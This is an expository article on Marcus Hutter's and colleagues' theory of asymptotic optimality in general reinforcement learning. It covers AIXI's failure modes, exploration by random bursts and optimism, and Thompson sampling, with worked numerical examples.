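# Marcus Hutter's work on asymptotic optimality and Thompson sampling in general reinforcement learning

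## The setting, and what it could mean to learn to act optimally

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence. He and several co-authors asked whether an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings can be guaranteed to end up acting optimally in them.

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. At each time step t, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might move its motors, the observations might come from its cameras, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action,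 after every possible history. In this theory, "agent" and "policy" mean the same thing. An environment is a rule that gives a probability for every observation and reward after each history and action.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Many results also assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Hutter and his co-authors drop both assumptions in general reinforcement learning, where the next reward may depend on the whole past, the agent may see only part of its environment, and a mistake may be permanent. They still assume that the true environment belongs to a countable environment class, the set of environments that the agent considers possible. This is usually the class of all environments that a computer program could generate.

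An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theory gives the reward at time t a weight γ_t and requires the weights to have a finite sum. This list of weights is the discount function. The most common one is geometric discounting, where γ_t = γ^t for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π after the history h_t (everything before step t) is the expected weighted reward from then on, divided by the weight that is left:

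V^π(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_t], where Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …

Dividing by Γ_t keeps values between 0 and 1 at every time step. Without it, any shortfall would shrink to zero just because the weights do, and every agent would eventually look optimal. The expectation is over both the environment's randomness and the policy's own future random choices. V*(h_t) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the same history.

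The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent has to look. It is the smallest number of steps that account for all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting it equals log ε / log γ, rounded up, whatever the agent's age. With γ = 0.9, for example, 22 steps account for all but a tenth of the weight. Some other discount functions make the agent more far-sighted as it gets older. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and the same ε of a tenth, the horizon is 9t, so at step 100 it is 900 steps. The agent may have to follow an unfamiliar course of action for a whole effective horizon to find out how good it is, so the horizon determines how long an experiment may take.

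### AIXI, and the trouble with its optimality

An agent that knew its environment would face only a planning problem. For the unknown case, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposed putting a weighted average of all the candidates in the place of the missing environment. The agent starts with a prior, a probability w(ν) for each environment ν in the class, and forms the mixture

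ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν.

AIXI is the policy that maximises value in ξ when the class contains all computable environments and w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. As the history grows, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior that gives more weight to the environments that predicted the history well. AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal because no program can implement it exactly.

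AIXI is defined so that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Hutter also argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but this stronger claim is hard to justify from optimality under that prior alone.

AIXI has a learning guarantee. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hutter, states its general form, which is that Bayesian predictions converge to the truth if the hypothesis class contains it, without Markov or stationarity assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Hutter, describes universal AI as "theoretically well understood". But the guarantee covers only predictions along the history that the agent itself produces. AIXI learns to predict correctly what its own policy will earn, though it may never find out what a different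 policy would have earned.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, averaged over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Orseau's proof rules out every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and its key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Leike's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which Hutter supervised, gives a short version of the argument. In environment A, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and an exploratory action leads to zero reward for almost all of the remaining discount weight. If a Bayesian agent kept exploring in A forever, its forecasts about its own policy would become accurate, so late in its life it would begin each exploration with a forecast close to zero. But A is deterministic and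 fits everything the agent has seen, so its posterior probability never falls below its prior w(A). The agent therefore assigns a value of at least w(A)/2 to always taking the safe action. An agent that maximises forecast value cannot choose a plan with a value near zero over one with a value of at least w(A)/2, so it must stop exploring at some step. Environment B matches A up to that step and rewards exploration generously afterwards. The agent's history is the same in both, so in B it keeps collecting 1/2 and from then on falls short of the optimum by 1/2 at every step. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

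An agent of this kind at least explores for a while. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that with an unlucky prior it may not explore at all. Their "dogmatic prior" works for any computable policy π, however foolish:

1. Build an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and that pays reward 0 for ever after the first departure from π.
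2. Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on this punishing environment and weight ε/2 on the original ξ.
3. Along π the two parts make identical predictions, so no observation ever shifts the balance between them. The punishing part keeps a posterior probability of 1/(1+ε).
4. A departure from π is then worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Whenever π itself has an expected value above ε, following π is the only optimal action.

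With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to being punished forever if it deviates from the prescribed policy, and it follows any such policy whose expected reward is more than a hundredth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a game of predicting bits, where each correct guess earns a reward of 1. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior copies that policy and does worse than coin tossing, even though it is optimal under its own prior.

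Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. The length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, on a universal Turing machine), and the dogmatic prior is the simplicity prior for an odd language. For ε = 0.01, programs from the ordinary language need only about seven extra bits to run on the odd one. In pure prediction, a change of language adds at most a constant to the number of errors. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never gets evidence against a wrong belief about an action it never takes. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. The objection is stronger for Markov decision processes without traps, where a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only such processes does become optimal, provided its horizon grows without bound.

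Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats a single action forever. So although the criterion seems objective because it mentions no prior, it rules out no policy in this class. To see why, suppose a second policy does better than the first in some environment. The two must then act differently after some history. The class also contains an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot dominate the first.

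### Standards that do not depend on a prior

In his thesis, Leike examines eight candidate notions of optimality and keeps one family, asymptotic optimality, as both achievable and independent of the prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class. Let Δ_t = V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) be the gap after the history h_t that the agent has actually produced. The versions of asymptotic optimality differ in how this gap must converge to zero.

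Lattimore and Hutter defined two of them. **Strong asymptotic optimality** requires

Δ_t → 0 with probability 1.

In the long run the agent makes no serious mistakes at all. **Weak asymptotic optimality** requires only that the average gap vanish:

(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_t)/t → 0 with probability 1.

Weak asymptotic optimality lets the agent keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this definition looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could allow fewer mistakes. They wanted the weakest requirement of its kind that still made sense, because no deterministic agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments, at least under any computable discount function.

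Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, work with a third version, **asymptotic optimality in mean**:

E[Δ_t] → 0.

Since the gap always lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than any fixed positive size going to zero. Bad mistakes may again recur for ever, but one is unlikely at any given late step. None of the three versions limits how long an agent may take to learn, so it could waste its first billion steps and still satisfy them all.

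**Regret** measures something else, the total reward lost over the first m steps:

R_m = max over π′ of E[r_1 + … + r_m under π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m under π].

Regret, R_m, ignores discounting and compares the agent's reward over the first m steps with that of the best policy that someone who knew the environment could have followed from the start. The usual requirement is that regret be sublinear, R_m/m → 0, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

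A two-armed bandit separates these standards. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Leike considers an agent that knows which arm is good but pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Just before each of these pulls, the gap is at least 1 − γ = 0.1. This happens infinitely often, so the agent fails the strong standard. Nothing here is random, so the expected gap equals the gap, and the agent also fails in mean. It meets the weak standard, because each bad pull lowers the value by 0.1 just before it, 0.09 one step earlier, 0.081 the step before that, and so on, adding at most 1 to the total gap. The first million steps contain 20 bad pulls, so the average gap over those steps is less than 0.00002. Regret after a million steps is 20, and it grows logarithmically.

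An agent that errs at random can meet the in-mean and weak standards but fail the strong one. Suppose that at each step t from step 2 on, the agent errs with independent probability 1/t, and each error commits it to two worthless pulls in a row. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent errs infinitely often. After the first pull of each pair, the second is certain and the gap is at least 0.1, so the strong standard fails. The in-mean standard holds because the chance of being halfway through a pair at step t is at most 1/(t−1). The weak standard holds because a million steps contain only about 13 pairs on average. The example needs two pulls per error because an agent that made only single worthless pulls would meet the strong standard. Value averages over future coin flips, and before step t the expected loss from them would be at most 1/t.

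Strong optimality implies the other two asymptotic versions but, as Leike notes, neither of those implies the other. The agent that errs at the powers of two is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. An agent can also be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. One example is an agent that, independently for each n, wastes the whole block of steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1) − 1 with probability 1/n. The probability of a mistake at a given step goes to zero over time, so the expected gap does too. But the agent wastes infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each one it has wasted at least half of its steps so far, so the time-average of the gap does not converge to zero.

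All three asymptotic versions also compare the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position, because V*(h_t) and V^π(h_t) both start from h_t, the history that the agent itself has brought about. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters a "hell" state with no way out therefore counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. Regret instead compares the agent with the best that was possible from the first step. If the agent's first action turns a reward of 1 at every step into 0 for ever, V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) is zero from step 2 onwards, but the regret after m steps is m.

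## What no agent can achieve, and two ways to explore: random bursts and optimism

Orseau's argument rules out only Bayesian agents with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other kind of agent could succeed in all deterministic computable environments, where a program computes each observation and reward from the history and the latest action. They found that whether an agent can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality depends on how far ahead it looks.

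### Why an agent that converges can miss something better

Their proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal uses two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy always plays up and has a value of 1/2. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose that some deterministic policy π is strongly optimal.

1. The next three steps carry 27% of the remaining weight. If π is about to play down three times in a row in μ, its value is at most 0.9³ × 1/2, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal policy cannot fall that far below 1/2 infinitely often, so after some step T it never plays three downs in a row.
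2. Build an environment ν that matches μ until step T. After that, up still gives 1/2 and down still gives 0, but the third down in a row gives 1, and so does every down from then on.
3. Since π never plays three downs in a row after T, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ and behaves the same way. Its value in ν is at most 1/2.
4. A policy that always plays down gets 0 twice and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. From step T on, π therefore falls short of the optimum by at least 0.31 at every step.

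The proof works even if the policy π is not computable. A program for ν only has to contain the number T, so ν is in the class even if no program could run π, and unlimited computing power would not help the agent. The same proof covers every computable discount function, with a run of downs long enough to carry a quarter of the remaining weight. But π must be deterministic, as Leike emphasises. A randomised agent can let its probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this advantage.

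Weak optimality allows long experiments if they become rare, but no computable deterministic policy achieves even that. An environment can run the program that computes the policy, then give a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action the program outputs and 1 when it takes any other. The policy earns nothing, while the optimal value is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter think this is less bad for artificial intelligence than it looks. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and the world is not usually an adversary of that kind, though another learning agent might be. Access to true random numbers might also get around the proof, since the environment could not predict them. Lattimore and Hutter left that question open, but thought a computable randomised policy was unlikely to succeed.

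For some discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose the action up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, and the agent must play down from some step t to step 2t to find out whether a reward of 1 follows. If an agent starts this experiment at step 1,000 and there is no such reward, its value is at least 1/16 below the optimum from step 1,000 to step 1,500. That is a quarter of the first 2,000 steps, so its average gap at step 2,000 is at least 1/64. The same calculation applies to an experiment that starts at any other step, so the average gap of an agent that keeps experimenting does not converge to zero. An agent that stops experimenting will miss the reward in an environment that introduces it after that point, where always playing down is worth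 about 5/8 and the agent gets at most 1/2.

Leike reports a later generalisation by Lattimore, which shows that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments unless, for every ε, the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age tends to zero. Power discounting, with weights t^(−β) and β > 1, never meets this condition, so no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class under it.

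### Exploring in random bursts

Under geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, so a long enough experiment takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life. Lattimore and Hutter used this to construct an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1. The agent has a list of all the environments in the class. Most of the time it takes the best action for the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history. But at step n it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and the agent chooses each action by flipping a fair coin. In its first million steps it starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly 95 steps exploring.

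The agent changes its model only finitely often, because it only moves down the list and can never pass the true environment. It may still settle on a false model. Suppose it does, and the best plan for this model keeps falling short of the true optimum on average. Then at a substantial share of steps, taking the truly best actions for one effective horizon would produce an observation or reward that contradicts the model. With probability 1, bursts start at infinitely many of these steps. Once the bursts are longer than the horizon, each of these has the same positive chance of taking the right actions by luck. Eventually one does, and the agent has to drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it. So the best plan for the final model, true or false, must be optimal on average, and the agent follows that plan for all but a vanishing fraction of the time.

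The bursts have to get longer because no fixed length is enough. Suppose every burst lasts five steps and up always gives 0.1. Down gives 0 until the agent has played it ten times in a row, and then gives 1. With γ = 0.9, always playing down has value 0.9^10, or about 0.35. An agent that currently thinks up is better would need two bursts almost back to back to discover this. The chance of that at step n shrinks like 1/n², so it happens only finitely often and may never happen. Longer fixed bursts fail in the same way when the required run is longer and the reward for up is smaller.

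The theorem gives no useful guarantee of how fast the agent learns. If exposing a false model takes one particular sequence of 22 actions, a burst of that length produces the sequence about once in four million tries. Bursts reach 22 steps only after about 3.6 billion steps, and the number of bursts by step n grows like log n, so four million bursts would take roughly e^(4,000,000) steps.

No program can run this agent on the full class, because no program can always find the first computable environment that fits a history. A program with a random number generator can run it on smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. Lattimore and Hutter expected the theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, which left open the cases between logarithmic and linear growth.

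They also expected that adding a similar exploration component would make AIXI weakly optimal. Lattimore later developed this idea into BayesExp, an agent for stochastic environments. As Leike describes it, BayesExp calculates at each step how much information about the true environment it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the ordinary Bayesian policy. As the threshold falls to zero over time, the exploration phases get longer. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists BayesExp as weakly optimal in all computable environments. BayesExp explores according to how much it expects to learn, whereas the 2011 agent explores at random. But because BayesExp makes no random choices, the limits on deterministic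 policies apply to it, including the one on far-sighted discounting.

### Optimism instead of bursts

An agent that explores in random bursts keeps giving up reward for them forever. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, showed that an agent can do without these bursts if the class of environments is small enough. Their basic agent starts with a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one. It picks the environment and policy that together give the highest value, and follows that policy. When an observation or reward contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and any others that no longer fit, then chooses again from the rest.

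This agent eventually acts optimally at every step. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there can be only finitely many, and after the last one the agent keeps the same model ν* forever. From then on:

- The agent's true value equals the value that ν* predicts, because ν* is right about everything that happens while the agent follows its plan.
- That prediction is at least as high as the best value in any remaining environment, because the agent chose ν* for being the most optimistic.
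- The true environment is still among those remaining, so the agent's value is at least the true optimum.

The model may still be false, but only about actions that the agent never takes. The argument also requires ν* to remain the most optimistic choice, which geometric discounting guarantees. All the remaining environments agree on the rewards so far, so if another plan looked better now, following the current plan up to this point and then switching would already have looked better when the agent made its choice.

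This does not conflict with the up-and-down proof, which requires the class to contain an environment for each possible T. A finite class contains only finitely many such environments.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, compare optimism with ordinary Bayesian planning on a line of six states. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. The reward is 0 at the left end and −1 in each of the four middle states. At the right end it is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the right end and staying there is worth about 3.1 in the good environment (without scaling values to between 0 and 1). In the bad environment, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. A Bayesian agent that gives the two environments equal probability values the trip at about −1.5, so it stays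 at the left end forever and never learns which environment it is in. It would need to be about two-thirds sure of the good environment before setting out. The optimistic agent plans for the good environment and goes. If the reward turns out to be −1, it walks back and never makes the trip again.

### Counting the mistakes

For the finite deterministic case there is also a bound on the number of bad steps. If the agent's model survives the next effective horizon, the agent is already within ε of optimal. Bad steps can therefore occur only shortly before a contradiction, and the true environment is never contradicted. With |M| environments in the class, the number of steps at which the agent is more than ε below the optimum is at most

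(|M| − 1) · (−log(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

Values here are unscaled, so with γ = 0.9 they range from 0 to 10. For 10 environments and ε = 0.1, the bound is 9 × 46.05, or 414 bad steps. The 2012 version used |M| instead of |M| − 1, which gives 460. The bound does not limit when the bad steps occur, and a contradiction could come very late.

The bound also grows in proportion to the number of environments. No agent can do better in general, but this is a poor result for large classes. Sunehag and Hutter improve it by building environments out of "laws". A law predicts some features of the next observation from the history and the action, and need not predict the others. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws together predict every feature and never conflict. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that uses it. The bound then grows in proportion to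 the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that make up a complete environment, instead of the number of environments.

Their example is an environment that always shows the same list of m binary features. There are 2^m such environments but only 2m laws, one for each value of each feature. With m = 20 and the same γ and ε as before, the first bound allows about 48 million bad steps and the bound with laws allows 921. The example only illustrates the counting, since a single observation would reveal the whole list. The same reduction is more useful in Markov decision processes, where learning one transition rules out every process in which that transition is different.

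In a stochastic environment, a false model may never strictly contradict the history, so the agent discards a model when the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any model gives. The agent also chooses its most optimistic model again at every step, since a model can stop being the most optimistic without being discarded. The chance that a given false model ever gives the history 1/z times the probability that the true model gives it is at most z. The agent therefore keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), which is 91% for 10 models and z = 0.01. A false model that is never discarded must eventually make the same predictions as the true one along the agent's own path, so the earlier argument applies again, up to any ε. A smaller z makes success more likely, but the agent then needs more evidence to discard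 a false model. Strong optimality requires success with probability 1, so this result falls slightly short of it.

The 2012 and 2015 papers give no bound on the number of mistakes for this stochastic agent. Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014) gives one for a version of BayesExp on finite stochastic classes. With 10 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 27 billion mistakes, compared with 414 in the deterministic case. Much of that increase is unavoidable in the worst case, because Lattimore and Hutter also prove a lower bound for all algorithms that matches their upper bound except for one logarithmic factor. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that an optimistic agent with a different test for discarding models can do about as well, but they prove it only for γ = 0, where only the next reward counts.

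### Is it rational to explore for its own sake?

Sunehag and Hutter also argue that optimism is rational. They consider an agent that is offered bets whose payoff, positive or negative, depends on an unknown outcome. In the classical theory, the agent accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite bet. Along with some other standard axioms, this forces the agent to judge every bet by a single probability distribution, as a Bayesian does. Sunehag and Hutter require only that an agent that rejects one side of a bet must accept the other, so it may be willing to take either side. An agent that satisfies their weaker axioms behaves as if it had several probability distributions and accepted any bet that looks profitable under at least one of them.

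A learning agent makes one choice at a time, so it doesn't take both sides of a bet at once, which could guarantee a loss in combination with other bets. It also often sees how a bet turns out only if it accepts. They allow the optimism because what the agent learns early can help it later.

Even these weaker axioms exclude phases of pure exploration. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. There is no reason to try the first, because its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An agent that explores only to reduce its uncertainty may try it anyway, because its value is more uncertain. An optimistic agent never would, but it would try an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85, because that option might be the best. Sunehag and Hutter therefore call BayesExp irrational, although Hutter also worked on it. However, the axioms do not show that an agent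 should be optimistic, because Bayesian agents with a single prior also satisfy them, including the one that never leaves the left end of the line.

Optimism can also be combined with AIXI, giving an agent that uses several priors at once and acts on whichever gives the highest expected reward. It converges to optimal behaviour if every prior gives the true environment enough weight and, at every step from some point on, at least one prior's expected reward is no lower than the true optimum. Sunehag and Hutter suggest using priors from several programming languages that seem natural, which reduces the dependence on the choice of language but does not remove it.

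### What optimism gives up in generality

The main drawback of optimism is that its best guarantees hold only for small classes of environments. They extend to compact classes, which a finite number of environments can approximate to any chosen accuracy, such as the class of all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The class of all computable environments is countable but not compact, so the agent has to start with a finite set of models and add more over time. It adds the next model only when the number of times its current models have substantially disagreed about its plan is below a limit that grows with time.

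For deterministic environments, this gives weak optimality if the budget grows more slowly than time, a result Sunehag and Hutter state formally for γ = 0. Slower growth means fewer mistakes in the long run but a longer wait until the true environment is added to the set. The agent has to keep adding models because it cannot tell whether the set already contains the true one.

They could not prove even weak optimality for countable classes of stochastic environments. Each new model can start a period of disagreement that is certain to end but has no known limit on its length, so they could not show that the fraction of time the agent spends making mistakes goes to zero. BayesExp, which they call irrational, has that guarantee.

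## Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike and colleagues showed that another way of exploring, Thompson sampling, is optimal in mean in every countable class, stochastic or not, and under every discount function, even those that rule out weak optimality for deterministic agents. The agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment ρ at random from the posterior, so that an environment with a posterior probability of 20% comes up one time in five.
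2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t), then draw again.

Because ε_t shrinks to zero over time, the agent commits to each sampled model for longer and longer, even under geometric discounting. With γ = 0.9, it commits for 22 steps when ε_t is 0.1 and for 44 when ε_t is 0.01. It does not change models during that time, even if an observation refutes the sampled model ρ.

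AIXI follows the plan that does best on average across the environments it considers possible. A Thompson sampling agent draws one of those environments at random and follows the best plan for it. This avoids Orseau's "good enough effect". An environment that rewards exploration may have too little weight to change AIXI's plan, but a Thompson sampling agent will eventually draw it and explore.

Leike and colleagues trace the method to William Thompson, who proposed it for bandits in 1933. In 2000 Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes, without a theoretical analysis, and suggested keeping each sampled policy for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extended it to general reinforcement learning in 2010. Their agent sampled a new environment at every step, and they proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal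 policy. But their proof required a finite class of environments and two strong assumptions, one of which is close to assuming that the agent can always return to an earlier situation.

The 2016 agent follows Strens's suggestion because some rewards appear only after a long, unfamiliar series of actions. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues say in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, for a whole effective horizon each time. Suppose that only one environment, with a posterior probability of 1%, recommends a particular 22-step plan. An agent that commits to each environment it draws tries the plan about once in 100 draws. An agent that draws again at every step has to draw that environment 22 times in a row, with a probability of 10^(−44). If the horizon also keeps growing, the agent that redraws may never complete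 the plan.

### Why the agent becomes optimal in mean

By the theorem, E[Δ_t] → 0 in every environment of the class, provided the prior gives each one positive probability. The proof has four steps.

1. The posterior settles. By the agent's own forecast, the probability it gives an environment is as likely to rise as to fall on average, so its expected change is zero. Probabilities that behave like this converge, and the true environment's does not converge to zero. Late enough, a finite set of surviving models, including the true one, holds nearly all the probability, and their shares barely move.
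2. The surviving models agree about what the agent's own behaviour will produce. If they did not, new observations would keep shifting the shares.
3. They also agree about each other's optimal policies. Each survivor keeps a share of at least some w_min > 0. Looking one horizon ahead can take in two draws, so the agent follows any given survivor's policy throughout with probability at least w_min². If two models differ by d in the probability they give some outcome of that policy, they differ by at least w_min² · d about the agent's actual behaviour. With w_min = 0.1 and d = 0.2, that is 0.002. Step 2 sends this difference to zero, so d must go to zero too.
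4. The sampled policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment μ. Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν, and π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies of μ and the sampled ρ. Then

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ.

The agent can still draw a model outside the surviving set. The probability of this goes to zero, but it may keep happening, so the proof gives optimality in mean but not strong optimality. The proof gives no rate of convergence, because neither the size of w_min nor the time when the posterior settles is known in advance. It also doesn't extend directly to models with continuous parameters, because the true environment then usually has a prior probability of zero.

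A Thompson sampling agent does not need to identify the true environment, and it learns less than BayesExp does. BayesExp investigates everything, including regions already known to have low rewards, whereas Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be optimal in some environment with nonzero posterior probability.

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists it as weakly optimal but cites their 2016 paper, which proves only optimality in mean.

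### A detour the agent keeps taking

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give a counterexample, developed with Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent has two actions, which can be called "stay" and "go". In the true environment, staying at home gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Going takes the agent halfway down a side path, where it can turn back or continue to the end. Continuing takes one step longer than turning back, and the agent earns nothing until it is home again. For every k, the class also contains an environment that is identical until step k, when the end of the path starts leading to a place with higher rewards.

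The agent cannot rule out that a door has opened since its last visit. Any environment in which one has opened still fits the history, so that environment's posterior probability is at least its prior. The agent keeps at least that chance of drawing the environment until it walks down the path to check. It therefore makes the trip infinitely often with probability 1.

Halfway down the path, turning back has a value of γ/2, or 0.45 at γ = 0.9. But the agent has committed to going on, which has a value of at most γ²/2, or 0.405, so it falls short by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

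Thompson sampling is still optimal in mean because the trips become rare. Suppose the prior gives 1/2 to the true environment and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to environments whose doors open at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. A trip at step 20 rules out the first 20 doors and leaves a total probability of about one in a million for all later ones, so the next trip takes about a million draws.

The agent fails here because of the same commitment that lets it complete long experiments. If it resampled halfway down the path, it would almost certainly turn back. Leike and colleagues expected that resampling at every step could give strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but they did not prove it.

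### Strong optimality for a bounded horizon

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Their agent, Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), needs a bounded horizon. This means that for each ε > 0, there is a fixed number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

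The 2011 impossibility proof depended on a step T after which a deterministic agent never plays "down" three times in a row. A randomised agent need not have such a step. For example, it could play down at step t with independent probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. In the environment where up gives 1/2 and down gives 0, its value is then about 0.05 below the optimum at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step one million. This gap goes to zero, but the chance of three downs in a row is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 such runs occur infinitely often, and the agent finds the hidden reward whatever T is. A deterministic agent cannot spread out the loss this way, because its value drops by the full amount just before each run.

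That schedule works only for runs of three, whereas Inq considers experiments, or "expeditions", of every length m. Inq usually takes the action that maximises expected reward under its posterior, as AIXI does. At each step, for each m, it also has a chance of taking the next action of the m-step expedition from which it expects to learn most. This chance is proportional to the expected information gain, which measures how far the posterior would move, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. For m = 5, the limit is 1/150 per step, so the chance of choosing the same expedition five times in a row is at most about one in 76 billion.

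This is enough because the amount of information to gain is finite, provided the prior has finite entropy. If expeditions of some length kept offering a substantial expected gain, Inq would keep completing them and gain more information than exists. So the expected gain goes to zero with probability 1, and so does the probability of exploring. Inq's forecasts over any fixed number of steps become accurate for every course of action, including those it does not take. With a bounded horizon, Inq needs only these forecasts to choose a nearly optimal policy.

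If the horizon grew without limit, it could extend beyond what Inq had learned. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that in that case no agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, can be strongly optimal in all of them. Inq is computable only for smaller classes of environments, such as finite classes.

All the agents so far use models of their environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a slightly weaker guarantee for AIQI, an agent without one. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ it acts at random. For any ε > 0 chosen in advance, its settings can be such that, with probability 1, the long-run gap is at most ε:

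lim sup Δ_t ≤ ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001 and the predictions to cover at least 66 steps of reward. The gap may not shrink to zero, because AIQI never stops acting at random.

The guarantee holds for discounting that is geometric or faster. It also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors AIQI considers must include the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct prediction depends on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The guarantee applies only when AIQI learns from its own behaviour. If another policy generated the history, AIQI may learn how well that policy does after each action and still choose badly, even in cases where AIXI would become optimal.

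### From optimality in mean to low regret

Because regret also counts the lasting cost of earlier mistakes, a low value gap implies low regret only if the agent can make up for them. Leike and colleagues call this recoverability:

sup over π of | E[V*(h_t) under π*] − E[V*(h_t) under π] | → 0.

The first term is the best value still available at step t to an agent that has followed the optimal policy π* so far. The second is the best value available to one that has followed π, however bad π is. The condition requires only that the optimal policy can make up the loss from following π. It is weaker than ergodicity, which requires a return to the starting state under every policy.

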